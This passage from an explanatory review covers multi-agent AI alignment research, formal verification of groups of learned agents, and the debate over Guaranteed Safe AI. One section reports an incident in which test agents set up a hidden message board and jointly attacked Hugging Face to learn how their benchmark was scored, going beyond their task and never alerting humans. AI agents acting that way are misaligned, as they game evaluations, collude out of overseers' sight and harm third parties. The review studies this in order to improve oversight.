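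They acknowledge substantial limits to their claim. They studied two applications, and other designs might make a team more aligned than a single agent. Penalties by federal agencies are a rough guide to what is wrong, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it trained these models on its specification. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, their shorter account, states that not all AI organizations are less ethical than single agents. Their practical conclusion is that safety results for a single agent do not certify a system of several. One reliable counterexample is enough to support this conclusion, and the Opus 4.1 results provide it.

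Shen and colleagues write that "alignment does not compose by default". Großmann extends the point to whole collectives, arguing that even an aligned one may do harm once it interacts with people, institutions and changing incentives. Neither claim rules out composition in every case, and the junction proof did compose after someone had chosen promises that fit together.

### When more aligned agents made the group worse

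*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports simulations in which giving good instructions to more members of a group sometimes harmed the group, so the benefits of aligning each agent did not simply add up. Iatrogenesis is the medical term for harm caused by treatment.

Each simulation put ten language-model agents in a fictional residential facility for 15 rounds of conversation. A fixed script introduced increasing sexual coercion and punished those who resisted. Fukui varied how many of the ten had a prompt of about 200 tokens telling them to protect vulnerable people and refuse to take part in harm. He ran 1,584 simulations across 16 languages.

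The main outcome, the "collective pathology index", rises with the number of utterances that contain private monologue or sexual content and falls with the number that contain protective speech. In the first study, which ran 150 simulations, giving the prompt to more agents lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. Across 16 languages, the prompt lowered the index in eight and either raised it or had no effect in the other eight.

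These results call for caution. Programs counted utterances by keyword, so they could not distinguish agents who named a sexual act to condemn it from those who encouraged it. A group that protested in explicit terms could therefore look more pathological. Any text in brackets or asterisks counted as private monologue, so that measure may partly reflect how a model formats text in a given language. The reversal in Japanese also depended on the model, whereas the benefit in English appeared in all three model families that Fukui tested.

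A second index, for "dissociation", is harder to interpret. It rises with private monologue and protective speech and falls with sexual content. But the prompt included instructions to protect others and refuse to join in, so agents that followed it would tend to raise the index. The increase that Fukui found in 15 of 16 languages is therefore partly a result of how the index is defined.

The design also limits what the results show about alignment in general. The treatment was a short prompt rather than a change in training, and Fukui tested only one scenario. Fukui describes the prompt as English throughout in one passage but lists it among the translated materials in another. If it was in English, the agents in Japanese groups were following instructions in one language while talking in another. Fukui did register three of the four studies in advance and publish the conversation logs,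 so others can rescore the logs with a better measure. Until somebody does, the results are a good reason to test a team in every language it will use, but weak evidence that aligned agents make groups worse.

### Peers as a reason to continue

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine what the agents had written and done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity benchmark, many of them on tasks that turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked.

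The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others wanted to help what they called the collective, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. Testing an agent alone could not have revealed either kind of reasoning, because it would have had no peers to imitate or help.

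The peers' influence is less clear. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping peers or the collective. An agent could have more than one motive, and METR did not have time to check the classification in detail. Over 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined the attack. But they were not a random sample of the tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, because most agents on the board had found it while looking for ways to cheat.

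Many of the agents were already trying to cheat before they had contact with other agents, so the incident is not a clean case of aligned agents becoming misaligned together. The group gave them shared discoveries, assignments and a justification, which turned separate attempts into a joint attack. The incident also lacked a comparison group of similar agents without a message board. METR's researchers had six days for about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any.

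The most basic lesson for verification is that once the agents found a channel to communicate, any conclusion about one agent that assumed it was isolated from the others was no longer justified.

### Correction, and the case for better role design

Agents in groups sometimes restrain one another. During the same incident, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents on the message board to approve or veto the idea. One vetoed it as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the plan. A different agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Such cases were rare, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human. Agents corrected one another's factual mistakes much more readily, for example by debunking another agent's false forecast, but these corrections served the goal they already shared.

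Strange Loop Canon's blog essay *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* attributes group failures to agents keeping to their job descriptions. Each agent behaves reasonably within its role, later agents do not question what earlier ones wrote, and the organization ends up with a false picture of its situation. A single agent in the same scenario did not drift. The essay suggests adding an agent to track the overall state, but this is speculative and untested.

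Shen and colleagues' findings partly support this view, since the agents with broad roles were the ones who noticed ethical problems. They sampled 90 consultancies with between 3 and 16 agents, some hierarchical, some flat, and some arranged around a central agent. The arrangement had little effect on ethics. The number of agents with prompts encouraging them to ignore ethics mattered more, and even a few of these agents lowered the ethics scores of an otherwise well-meaning consultancy. So if poor design is to blame, the fault probably lies more in each agent's instructions and responsibilities than in how the agents are arranged.

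*Institutional AI* proposes to govern the group directly, with rules that the agents' environment enforces through monitoring and incentives. For the refund team, the simplest such rule is a check at the refund tool, which applies no matter which agent calls it or what the others failed to pass on. A vaguer requirement has to reach the agents themselves. A manager agent can copy "serve the customer's legitimate wishes" into every assignment, but each agent still has to interpret the phrase from the part of the case it can see.

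## Proving properties of several learned agents together

Verifying a single network settles what it can output in one situation. Warehouse robots make decisions over and over, and each decision changes what the other robots observe next. A proof of the junction rule therefore has to follow a loop, which Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, describe with three relations for each time step t. In slightly simplified notation:

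oᵢ(t) = Oᵢ(x(t))

aᵢ(t) = πᵢ(oᵢ(1), …, oᵢ(t))

x(t+1) ∈ τ(x(t), a₁(t), …, aₛ(t))

Here x is the state of the whole floor, oᵢ is what robot i observes, πᵢ is its policy and aᵢ is its action. The function τ gives a set of possible next states, because a wheel may slip or a shelf may weigh more than usual. The proof must cover every state in that set.

The number of cases to check grows quickly with the number of agents. Five robots on a floor of 100 cells have 100⁵, or 10¹⁰, joint positions. Robots with continuous positions have infinitely many, so most methods use equations and ranges instead of listing states. The main problem is then the number of ways the neurons can be on or off. If three agents each have 100 undecided ReLU neurons per step, ten steps give 3,000 on-or-off choices, or about 10⁹⁰³ combinations.

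### How errors build up

*Reachability analysis* computes a set that is guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. If the set contains no forbidden state, the system is safe. The set usually also includes states the system can't reach, and in a loop these extra states become part of the input to the next step.

Suppose a robot starts within 1 metre of the middle of an aisle, and its network steers it halfway back to the middle at each step. If x is the robot's offset from the middle, the network outputs u = −x/2, and the next offset is x + u = x/2. After ten steps the robot is within a millimetre of the middle.

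Interval bounds give a very different result. At the start, x lies between −1 and 1, so u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two ranges puts the next offset between −1.5 and 1.5. Because the method doesn't track that u is negative whenever x is positive, its range grows by half at every step and extends almost 58 metres to each side after ten steps.

Methods that use linear bounds instead of intervals keep the relationship between x and u, and they get this example right. But they still add some slack for each undecided neuron and each nonlinear term in the equations of motion, and this slack also builds up.

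### One controller in a loop

An annual comparison of tools shows roughly what is possible for a single neural controller. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, present results for four tools on 12 problems. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers.

In one of the easier problems, one car follows another. All four tools proved, in about three seconds or less, that the gap stays safe for five seconds after the car in front brakes. The front car's motion is scripted, so the problem has only one agent and a moving obstacle.

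It is much harder to prove that a quadrotor with 12 state variables settles at a target altitude within five seconds. The tool CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour and had to split the starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank the range of each starting value to a hundredth of its original width.

Nobody has solved the verification problem in which one spacecraft docks with another. The spacecraft behaves well in simulation, but the set of possible states that CORA computes grows rapidly, much as the intervals did in the aisle example. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this mainly to the safety rule, a curved function of position and speed. Across the problems, the verdicts have hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach has become two to four times faster on several of them.

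The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. In one of the problems, two alternative controllers were tested on the same task, steering a simulated robot around an obstacle. The first was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second was trained on whole sets of states instead of single states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

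### Unrolling the loop

Akintunde and colleagues avoid the build-up of slack by describing the loop exactly. Their tool, VENMAS, makes a copy of every variable for each time step and writes the perception networks, the coded decision rules and the motion as mixed-integer constraints. A solver then looks for a starting state and a sequence of choices that break the property within k steps. If no such combination exists, the property holds for those k steps. Apart from small rounding tolerances in the solver, the method is sound and complete as long as the motion is piecewise linear.

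If the property is about what one agent can achieve whatever another does, the tool has to consider every response by the second agent to each of the first agent's options. It can put all these branches into a single program or write a separate program for each combination. Separate programs can run in parallel, and the search can stop at the first violation, but neither version was faster in every test.

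The test case was two aircraft, each with its own collision-avoidance system. Each system had nine networks, one for each piece of advice it might have given a second earlier, and each network had seven hidden layers of 45 neurons. The pilots could choose between two accelerations every second. The aircraft started dangerously close in altitude, and the tool checked whether one pilot could bring about a safe vertical distance after k seconds. For two of the four starting altitudes, the better of the tool's two versions found the answer for k = 5 in about ten seconds. For the other two, both versions reached the one-hour time limit at k = 4. Each run covered a range of only four feet in relative altitude, with the speeds and the time to the encounter fixed.

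A positive answer can also overstate what a pilot could do in practice. The logic uses "non-uniform" strategies, which let an agent act differently in two situations that look the same to it. The proof shows that a good response exists in each situation, but the pilot may lack the information to choose it.

### Agents with memory and rules without an end

Some policies have a memory, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step and reads at the next. Hosseini and colleagues extend unrolling to such agents. They illustrate the difficulty with a tiny network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1, and one memory value z that starts at 0:

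y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

new z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + old z)

The value z stays at 0 because y₁ is never larger than y₂. Interval bounds don't capture this relation. They depend only on y₁ being at most 1 and y₂ being at least 0, so they allow z to rise by 1 at each step. An exact solver can prove that z stays at 0, but it is slow. Hosseini and colleagues therefore compute the faster interval bounds first, use them to decide as many neurons as possible, and leave the rest to the solver. In a simulated moon landing with a single agent, this cut the time to check ten steps from 23–37 minutes to 7–9 minutes.

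Unrolling can show that a rule fails at step 8, but no number of steps can prove that it holds forever. To prove that, Hosseini and colleagues look for an *inductive invariant*, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system cannot leave. If every state in the set obeys the rule, the system will always obey it. They tested this on a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units that balances a pole on a moving cart. For each of four limits on the pole's angle, they proved in under 12 seconds that the network keeps the pole within the limit indefinitely. They replaced the sines and cosines in the real equations of motion with piecewise-linear approximations, so the proof applies to the approximate equations.

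Disproving "the robot eventually reaches the loading bay" requires a different kind of evidence, because the robot might always arrive later. A path that returns to exactly the same state, memory included, without ever reaching the bay is enough, because the robot can then repeat the loop forever. However, the algorithm that Hosseini and colleagues print checks a weaker condition. It reports a loop if the set of states possible at one time overlaps with the set possible at another.

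This can give a wrong answer. Suppose a robot starts somewhere in the first 1.5 metres of an aisle and moves forward 1 metre per step. It could start at 1.2 metres, or it could start at 0.2 metres and reach 1.2 metres after one step. The sets overlap, but no robot returns to an earlier position, and every robot reaches the end of the aisle. A correct algorithm must find both visits on a single path. The solver's constraints would allow this, and the software may already do it, but the paper's negative results for "eventually" need rechecking.

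No method of this kind can work every time, because the unbounded problem is undecidable. Hosseini and colleagues prove undecidability for agents with memory. They also point out a mistake in an earlier proof by Akintunde's team for agents without memory, which uses ReLU neurons to build a function with jumps, although ReLU networks can only compute continuous functions. The mistake looks repairable, because the encoding can leave gaps between the numbers that represent a machine's tape, and a continuous function can rise within a gap.

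All the proofs that hold for an unlimited number of steps concern single agents. With several agents, Hosseini and colleagues checked only whether one agent reaches a landmark and stays there, or keeps coming back, over at most nine steps. They used groups of two and four agents, each with two recurrent layers of eight units. The running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

### Working backwards from a collision

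Reachability analysis has trouble with agents that avoid each other. A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Many tools use convex sets, which have no gaps or dents, and a convex set that contains both routes also contains the obstacle between them. The tool then cannot rule out a collision, even if the robot always avoids one.

Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024), in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, work backward from collisions instead. Let C be the set of relative positions of two robots that count as a collision. The *backprojection set* P contains every relative position from which the robots' networks would take them into C at the next step. If P lies entirely inside C, the robots can collide at the next step only if they are already colliding, so robots that start apart never collide.

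For example, suppose two robots in an aisle collide if they are within 1 metre of each other, and their networks multiply the distance d between them by 1.2 at each step. To be within 1 metre at the next step, they must be within 0.83 metres now, which is already a collision. P is therefore inside C, so the robots are safe. If the networks halved the distance instead, every d up to 2 metres would lead to a collision, so P would extend beyond C.

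The tool, ReBAR, computes a convex over-estimate of P. It chooses several directions and solves a mixed-integer program for each to find how far P extends in that direction. Each program covers only one step, so its size does not depend on how long the robots run. ReBAR also allows for errors in the robots' measurements of their positions.

Dong and colleagues used this method to prove that a moving robot never hits a stationary one, which a forward analysis had failed to do. They then tried it on two moving robots whose networks had learned to imitate a standard avoidance rule. The networks imitated the rule closely, but P extended beyond C, so the tool could not prove that they were safe everywhere. The computation took 11 seconds. P included positions that two million random simulations had not shown to be dangerous. Some of these may be harmless, because P is an over-estimate. Any position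 outside P is still safe for one more step, and a robot can check its current position against P in about 1.4 milliseconds.

For larger groups, ReBAR examines each pair separately. In a group of ten robots, checking each pair took a little over five minutes, so one computer would need about four hours for all 45 pairs. This experiment measured only computing time. The ten robots had not been trained to avoid each other, and Dong and colleagues do not report a proof that the group is safe.

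### A robot caught between two others

A proof that puts only two robots on the floor at a time can miss collisions that happen when a third is present. Suppose robot B always backs away from its nearest neighbour. It is safe when alone with either A or C, but when it is between them it may back away from A and into C.

The method of Dong and colleagues covers the case where robot A's position makes B back into C. Each network takes in the positions of all the robots, and when the solver checks B and C, it can place A anywhere. It would therefore find the position of A that causes the collision, and the pair would fail. If every pair passes, no two robots collide, however crowded the floor is, provided they all stay within the area the solver checked.

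The solver produces false alarms because it can place robot A where it could never be, such as on top of robot B. Each additional robot adds inputs to every network, so a proof for ten robots does not apply to eleven.

The test is also very strict for vehicles with momentum. Two carts 1.5 metres apart and moving fast towards each other have not collided, but they may be unable to stop in time. Some collision-free states therefore lead to a collision even with the best possible controller, so P cannot lie inside C. A proof for such carts must exclude these states from the start.

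### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* is a way to exclude them. It is a function B that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every forbidden state x.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every possible next state x′.

The system starts where B is zero or negative and can never leave that region, which contains no forbidden states. This region, defined by B, is an inductive invariant. The pairwise test in the previous method amounts to trying one region, the set of all states where the robots are not colliding, while a barrier certificate can use a smaller one.

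Take a cart that is d metres from a parked robot and moves towards it at v metres per step, where v is a whole number. At each step it moves v metres closer, and its network then reduces v by 1 until the cart stops. A distance of less than 1 metre is forbidden. The cart needs v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 metres to stop, so a suitable certificate is

B = v(v + 1)/2 + 1 − d

In every forbidden state, d is less than 1, so B is positive. Each step reduces both the stopping distance and d by v, so B stays the same and cannot become positive. At 3 metres per step, the cart is safe if it starts at least 7 metres away. From 7 metres, it moves to 4, 2 and finally 1 metre away. If it starts at 1.5 metres, B is 5.5, and the certificate correctly gives no guarantee.

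Finding B is hard because there are infinitely many candidate functions, and B has to meet the conditions in every state. For complicated systems, engineers can train a second network to serve as B. They do not need to trust this training, because a verifier can check the three conditions afterwards.

Checking a given B is easier than finding one, because there is only one function to consider. It is also easier than unrolling the loop, because the third condition involves a single step. For the three agents with 100 undecided neurons each, the verifier has to handle 300 on-or-off choices plus those in two copies of B, no matter how long the agents run, while unrolling ten steps involves 3,000. If the check fails, the verifier returns a state that breaks one of the conditions, and the engineer can add that state to the training data and try again.

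The certificate problems in the 2026 verifier competition had at most six state variables, whereas five robots moving in two dimensions have 20, because each needs two variables for position and two for velocity. One way to keep the problem small is to give each pair or neighbourhood of robots its own certificate. The verifier must then allow for every position the remaining robots could take, or the proof will not cover cases where a robot is caught between two others.

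### Any number of identical agents

The proofs described so far apply to a fixed number of agents, but a warehouse operator may add more robots. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, presents a method that covers groups of any size. In its model, every agent is a copy of one template, with a perception network and coded rules for choosing actions, and all agents start in the same state.

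The method depends on a restriction on what agents can observe. An agent can react when at least one agent in the group takes a certain action, but it cannot tell which agents took it or how many. For example, a robot could respond to "some robot entered the junction" but not to "two robots entered the junction".

Under this restriction, the verifier only needs to track which states contain at least one agent, not the exact number of agents. Kouvaros and colleagues represent the whole crowd by a single *zero-one agent*, whose state is the set of occupied states. Suppose that some agents are resting and each may either keep resting or get up. Whether the crowd has three agents or three thousand, the zero-one agent has the same three possible next states: all still resting, all up, or some of each.

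To prove that any two agents satisfy a rule on every path, the verifier checks two ordinary agents together with the zero-one agent. It also checks two ordinary agents alone, since the group may contain no others. If both checks succeed, the rule holds for every group of two or more agents, and if either fails, the rule is false for some group size. The method is therefore sound and complete, but only for a limited number of steps.

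Kouvaros and colleagues tested it on a game in which a colony needs guards. Each agent starts with 3 units of health. An agent loses 2 units when it guards and regains 1 when it rests while another agent guards. If nobody guards, every agent loses 3. A network with only eight hidden neurons decides whether an agent volunteers, and a volunteer may then guard or rest.

The first property checked was whether two agents can both be alive after a given number of steps. A colony of two can manage this for two steps but not for three. A colony of three can keep two members alive for five steps, and the method proves that every larger colony can too. The second property, that two or three agents always survive whatever the volunteers do, fails after one step because all the volunteers may choose to rest.

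The positive results therefore show only that survival is possible, and none of the tests guaranteed that something bad never happens in a colony of any size. The method could provide such a guarantee for a suitable system, but its restriction on observations excludes the warehouse robots, which sense how far away particular neighbours are. Checking time also rises steeply with the number of steps. With three ordinary agents and the zero-one agent, checking five steps took 37 minutes, and checking six exceeded the one-hour limit.

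### Replacing the networks with decision trees

For some systems, a designer can promise only a low probability of failure. PRISM is a widely used tool for calculating such probabilities in systems with finitely many states. Its extension PRISM-games handles several agents with competing goals, but it needs an explicit model of the game and does not take trained policies as input. Rui Yan and colleagues have studied stochastic games in which agents perceive the world through neural networks, though Dong and colleagues describe that work as limited to two agents.

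Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, make trained policies fit PRISM by replacing them. Their agents are simulated drones that search a grid of 20 by 20 cells for three targets and send each other messages. Each message is one of 128 codes whose use the drones learned in training. The method has four stages:

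1. Describe each situation with 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received.
2. Record 100,000 decisions by the networks and train a decision tree for each drone to make the same ones. This is called *distillation*. Each tree has about 1,800 yes-or-no questions.
3. Translate the trees and the rules of the grid into a PRISM model.
4. Calculate the probability that each property holds.

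With five drones, the trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of new decisions. PRISM calculated a collision probability of 0.3% per 200-step episode, below the limit of 1%. Of the 18 properties, 16 met their targets, including all five safety properties. The computation took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

These calculations are about the trees. To extend them to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal prove that the network's collision probability is at most the tree's plus the number of steps times the rate at which the two disagree. Here that bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. They acknowledge that this is uninformative, since no probability exceeds 1. The bound would guarantee the 1% limit only if the trees and networks disagreed on at most about 0.0035% of decisions.

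The evidence that the result for the trees applies to the networks therefore comes from simulation. Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them. This is good evidence that drones controlled by the networks rarely collide in this simulator, but it doesn't depend on the trees. The trees add a model that an engineer can read and that PRISM can check again for other starting positions without new training. Most disagreements between trees and networks occurred in crowded areas, and only 7% occurred when drones were about to collide. This helps explain why the two collision rates are so close.

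Even the calculation about the trees is partly statistical. A joint model of all the drones would be too large, so PRISM examines two at a time and represents the others by their average behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs. The chance of any collision is at most the sum of the chances for all pairs, which is 0.41% for seven drones. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that the figure for each of the 21 pairs could be off by up to 0.08 percentage points, or 1.68 points in total. That could raise the sum to about 2.1%, although they write that it would still be well below 1%.

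The list of properties also contains an inconsistency. One property requires the drones to capture at least three targets with a probability of at least 70%, and another requires them to capture all the targets with a probability of at least 50%. There are exactly three targets and both properties cover the same 200 steps, so they describe the same event. Yet the first counts as satisfied, while the second fails, with a capture probability of 43.8%. At least one result must be wrong. The cause may be a mistranslated property, which a model checker cannot detect by itself.

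The experiments do suggest that a developer who plans for verification can make it easier without giving up much performance, as with the robot that trained on sets of states. Farooq and Iqbal also distilled drones that exchange lists of continuous numbers instead of codes. These drones were about as good at the task, but their trees agreed with the networks on only 85 to 86% of decisions, and verification took at least three times as long.

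### The systems these methods can handle

The largest tests with several agents were all small:

| Method | Agents | Each agent's policy | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling (Akintunde and colleagues) | 2 | Nine networks with 315 hidden neurons each, plus coded rules | 5 |
| Unrolling with memory (Hosseini and colleagues) | 4 | Two recurrent layers of 8 units | 9 |
| Backward reachability (Dong and colleagues) | 10, for computing time only | 40 hidden neurons | Unlimited if the one-step test succeeds |
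| Zero-one agent (Kouvaros and colleagues) | Any number | 8 hidden neurons, plus coded rules | 5 |
| Distillation (Farooq and Iqbal) | 7 | Decision tree with about 1,800 questions | 200 |

Faster computers and better solvers will increase these numbers, but they won't remove the assumptions these methods share. The policies have to stay fixed, and the properties are about measurable quantities, such as distances, altitudes and health points. None of these properties comes close to "serve people's legitimate wishes".

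All the methods also need a description of how the world responds to the agents' actions. For robots and aircraft, the laws of motion provide most of it. For the refund team, an engineer can describe the refund tool exactly because it is ordinary code, but the engineer has no equation for predicting what a customer will write next.

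## Proofs about an open-ended environment

Suppose a customer asks another company's AI agent to get a refund from a retailer. The agent writes to the retailer's refund team, and the retailer knows nothing about the agent's training or instructions. The retailer's engineers want to prove that the team never refunds the same order twice. Their environment model contains one conversation per order, in which the team reads the order's record, pays if the record shows no earlier refund, and then marks the order as refunded. The proof is easy because the team will see the mark when it handles any later request. But the customer's agent opens two conversations about the order at once. The team reads the record in both conversations before marking the order as refunded in either, so the retailer pays twice.

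The proof contains no mistake. Let R(E, S) be the set of runs that the system S can produce in the modelled environment E. A proof of E, S ⊨ Φ shows that every run in R(E, S) satisfies Φ. The retailer needs every run in W, the set of runs that can happen in reality, to satisfy Φ. This follows from the proof only if W lies inside R(E, S), but the run with two conversations belongs to W and not to R(E, S). The proof's validity does not depend on how harmful the runs outside the model are.

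The engineers can loosen the model to let the customer's side open any number of conversations and send any text at any time. The proof then fails, with the double refund as the counterexample. If they change the refund tool so that it checks and marks the record in a single step that no other request can interrupt, the proof succeeds for every possible customer-side agent.

A more permissive model of the environment does not help prove a rule such as "refund damaged goods only if they arrived damaged". The team has to rely on what the customer's side sends, and if the model allows any message, some message will probably persuade a language model to refund undamaged goods. To prove the rule, the engineers would have to assume something about what customers' agents write, and that assumption might be false.

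### Other learned agents as part of the environment

Other learned agents are a less stable environment than a warehouse floor, which does not change because a robot has been proved safe on it. New agents can join, and a proof for a team that faces one customer-side agent does not cover a thousand of them telling each other which stories worked. Agents can also leave. If the team waits for a courier's agent to confirm each return and the courier shuts that agent down, "every refund request eventually gets an answer" becomes false, even though the team has not changed. A customer's agent, like the team's own rented models, can also change overnight when its supplier updates it.

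Adaptation is the hardest of these changes to model, because the verified agent can cause it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to the cars. A million safe test miles would then be a poor guide to the safety of later driving. For the refund team, suppose 1% of last year's customers told a false story and the team believed 2% of those stories. Two conversations in 10,000 then ended in an improper refund. A customer-side agent that tries many stories and reuses the successful ones could make that rate hundreds of times higher, even if the team's policy doesn't change.

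E must therefore include both the other agent's current policy and a rule for how that policy changes in response to the team's decisions. The retailer has no such rule for a language model that a stranger trained.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues make the most ambitious proposal for extending proofs to the outside world. Their framework, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, combines a world model (their term for the environment model), a safety specification and a verifier. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what can happen. The verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee, which can be a proof that a violation is impossible in the model, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that approaches the true value with more computation.

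In this proposal, the AI system suggests an action, and a *gatekeeper* lets the action through only if it passes verification, so no one has to verify the weights of a large network. In a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Steve Omohundro, one of the proposal's co-authors, describes a version in which the AI must supply a proof along with each solution. The gatekeeper only has to check the proof, which takes much less computation than finding it.

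Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so the assumptions are implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
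| Specification | 0: none | 4: logical formulas that use neural networks to recognise some concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much of the system's state space it has not covered. A sound proof about a small steering network is already at level 9. The refund rule, a hand-written formula for one limited property, is a level 3 specification. For small systems, the verifier is therefore the most advanced of the three parts, and the specification is the furthest from the top level.

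One system can combine different levels, such as an exact model of the refund tool and a very loose one of the customer's side. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, and the proof must hold for every behaviour in the set.

### The critics and Ammann's reply

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds have criticized the proposal in detail. Ammann quotes and answers Dickson's essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

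Dickson's premise is that a proof is about a simplified model, not the world. His example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard program was free of certain bugs, but no proof covered the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. Ammann accepts the premise but denies that it is fatal. The model has to be sound, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen, but it does not have to be exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 45. Soundness is the condition that W lies inside R(E, S). It is the right condition, but no proof can establish it, because W is not a mathematical object that anyone can write down.

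Dickson also argues that a model is useless without detailed and complete data about the starting state of the world. Ammann replies that only precise predictions need such data. She is right, since the proofs about robots in aisles already start from a range of positions.

The dispute is sharper over biology and society, where Dickson expects no adequate models soon. One example is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it cannot make anything dangerous. According to Dickson, predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann proposes a more cautious and much simpler test, which compares each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It still requires reliable predictions about proteins,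 and it covers only harm that begins with infection. In Omohundro's version, a safety board lists the permitted sequences, and the proof shows only that the machine refuses all others. That proof looks feasible, but it relies on the board to get the biology right, and a mistake in the list would go unnoticed.

Dickson expects guarantees to last for short periods at best. Ammann answers that short periods can be enough if a simple backup controller is always able to take over. The proof then only has to show that the backup will still be able to bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps. This suits a robot that can brake better than it suits the refund team, because stopping the team does not bring back money it has already sent.

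Another objection is that a buyer cannot tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. These might work for a machine the buyer controls, but they do not help a retailer dealing with a stranger's agent, because that agent comes with no proof to sign.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that the weights of even a small language model are far too complicated to reason about. Ammann largely agrees and replies that the guarantees are not about the weights. Hatfield-Dodds also raises a harder objection to answer, that a world model has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because somebody must now show that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend that time asking directly what could go wrong.

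Both Dalrymple and colleagues and Ammann respond that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This helps because a reviewer who reads "each order has one conversation" may ask why. But engineers often leave such an assumption unwritten, because a model with a single conversation per order cannot represent a second one.

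Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world it acts in must be predictable enough to model. This does not follow, because a planner only needs to predict one course of action that works, while a verifier has to rule out every course that does harm.

Ammann considers the approach unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and for problems that depend on what particular people do. She thinks it is better suited to electrical grids, supply chains and other domains that are scientifically well understood. By this standard, the refund tool is a good candidate for a guarantee, unlike the conversation with the customer.

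In a comment on her reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the work is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. He also thinks that planning to monitor the system for anomalies would be pointless if anybody believed the guarantee. That goes too far, because if a guarantee depends on a model, people have a reason to monitor whether the model still fits. He is more convincing when he calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter found the word unfair, because the proposal was then less than a year old and funded projects were under way.

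### What became of ARIA's programme

The most prominent of those projects was Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. It began under Dalrymple. Ammann, who has since succeeded him, describes the original plan in the programme's current thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). The plan was for advanced AI to do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. These successes would help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

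ARIA had intended to give one organisation an £18 million grant for the programme's machine-learning research, but in November 2025 it announced that it had dropped this track. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so the skills the grant was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won.

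ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding for applications in physical industries. These projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat interface. ARIA explains on its programme page that rapid progress had refuted a hypothesis behind the plan, namely that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

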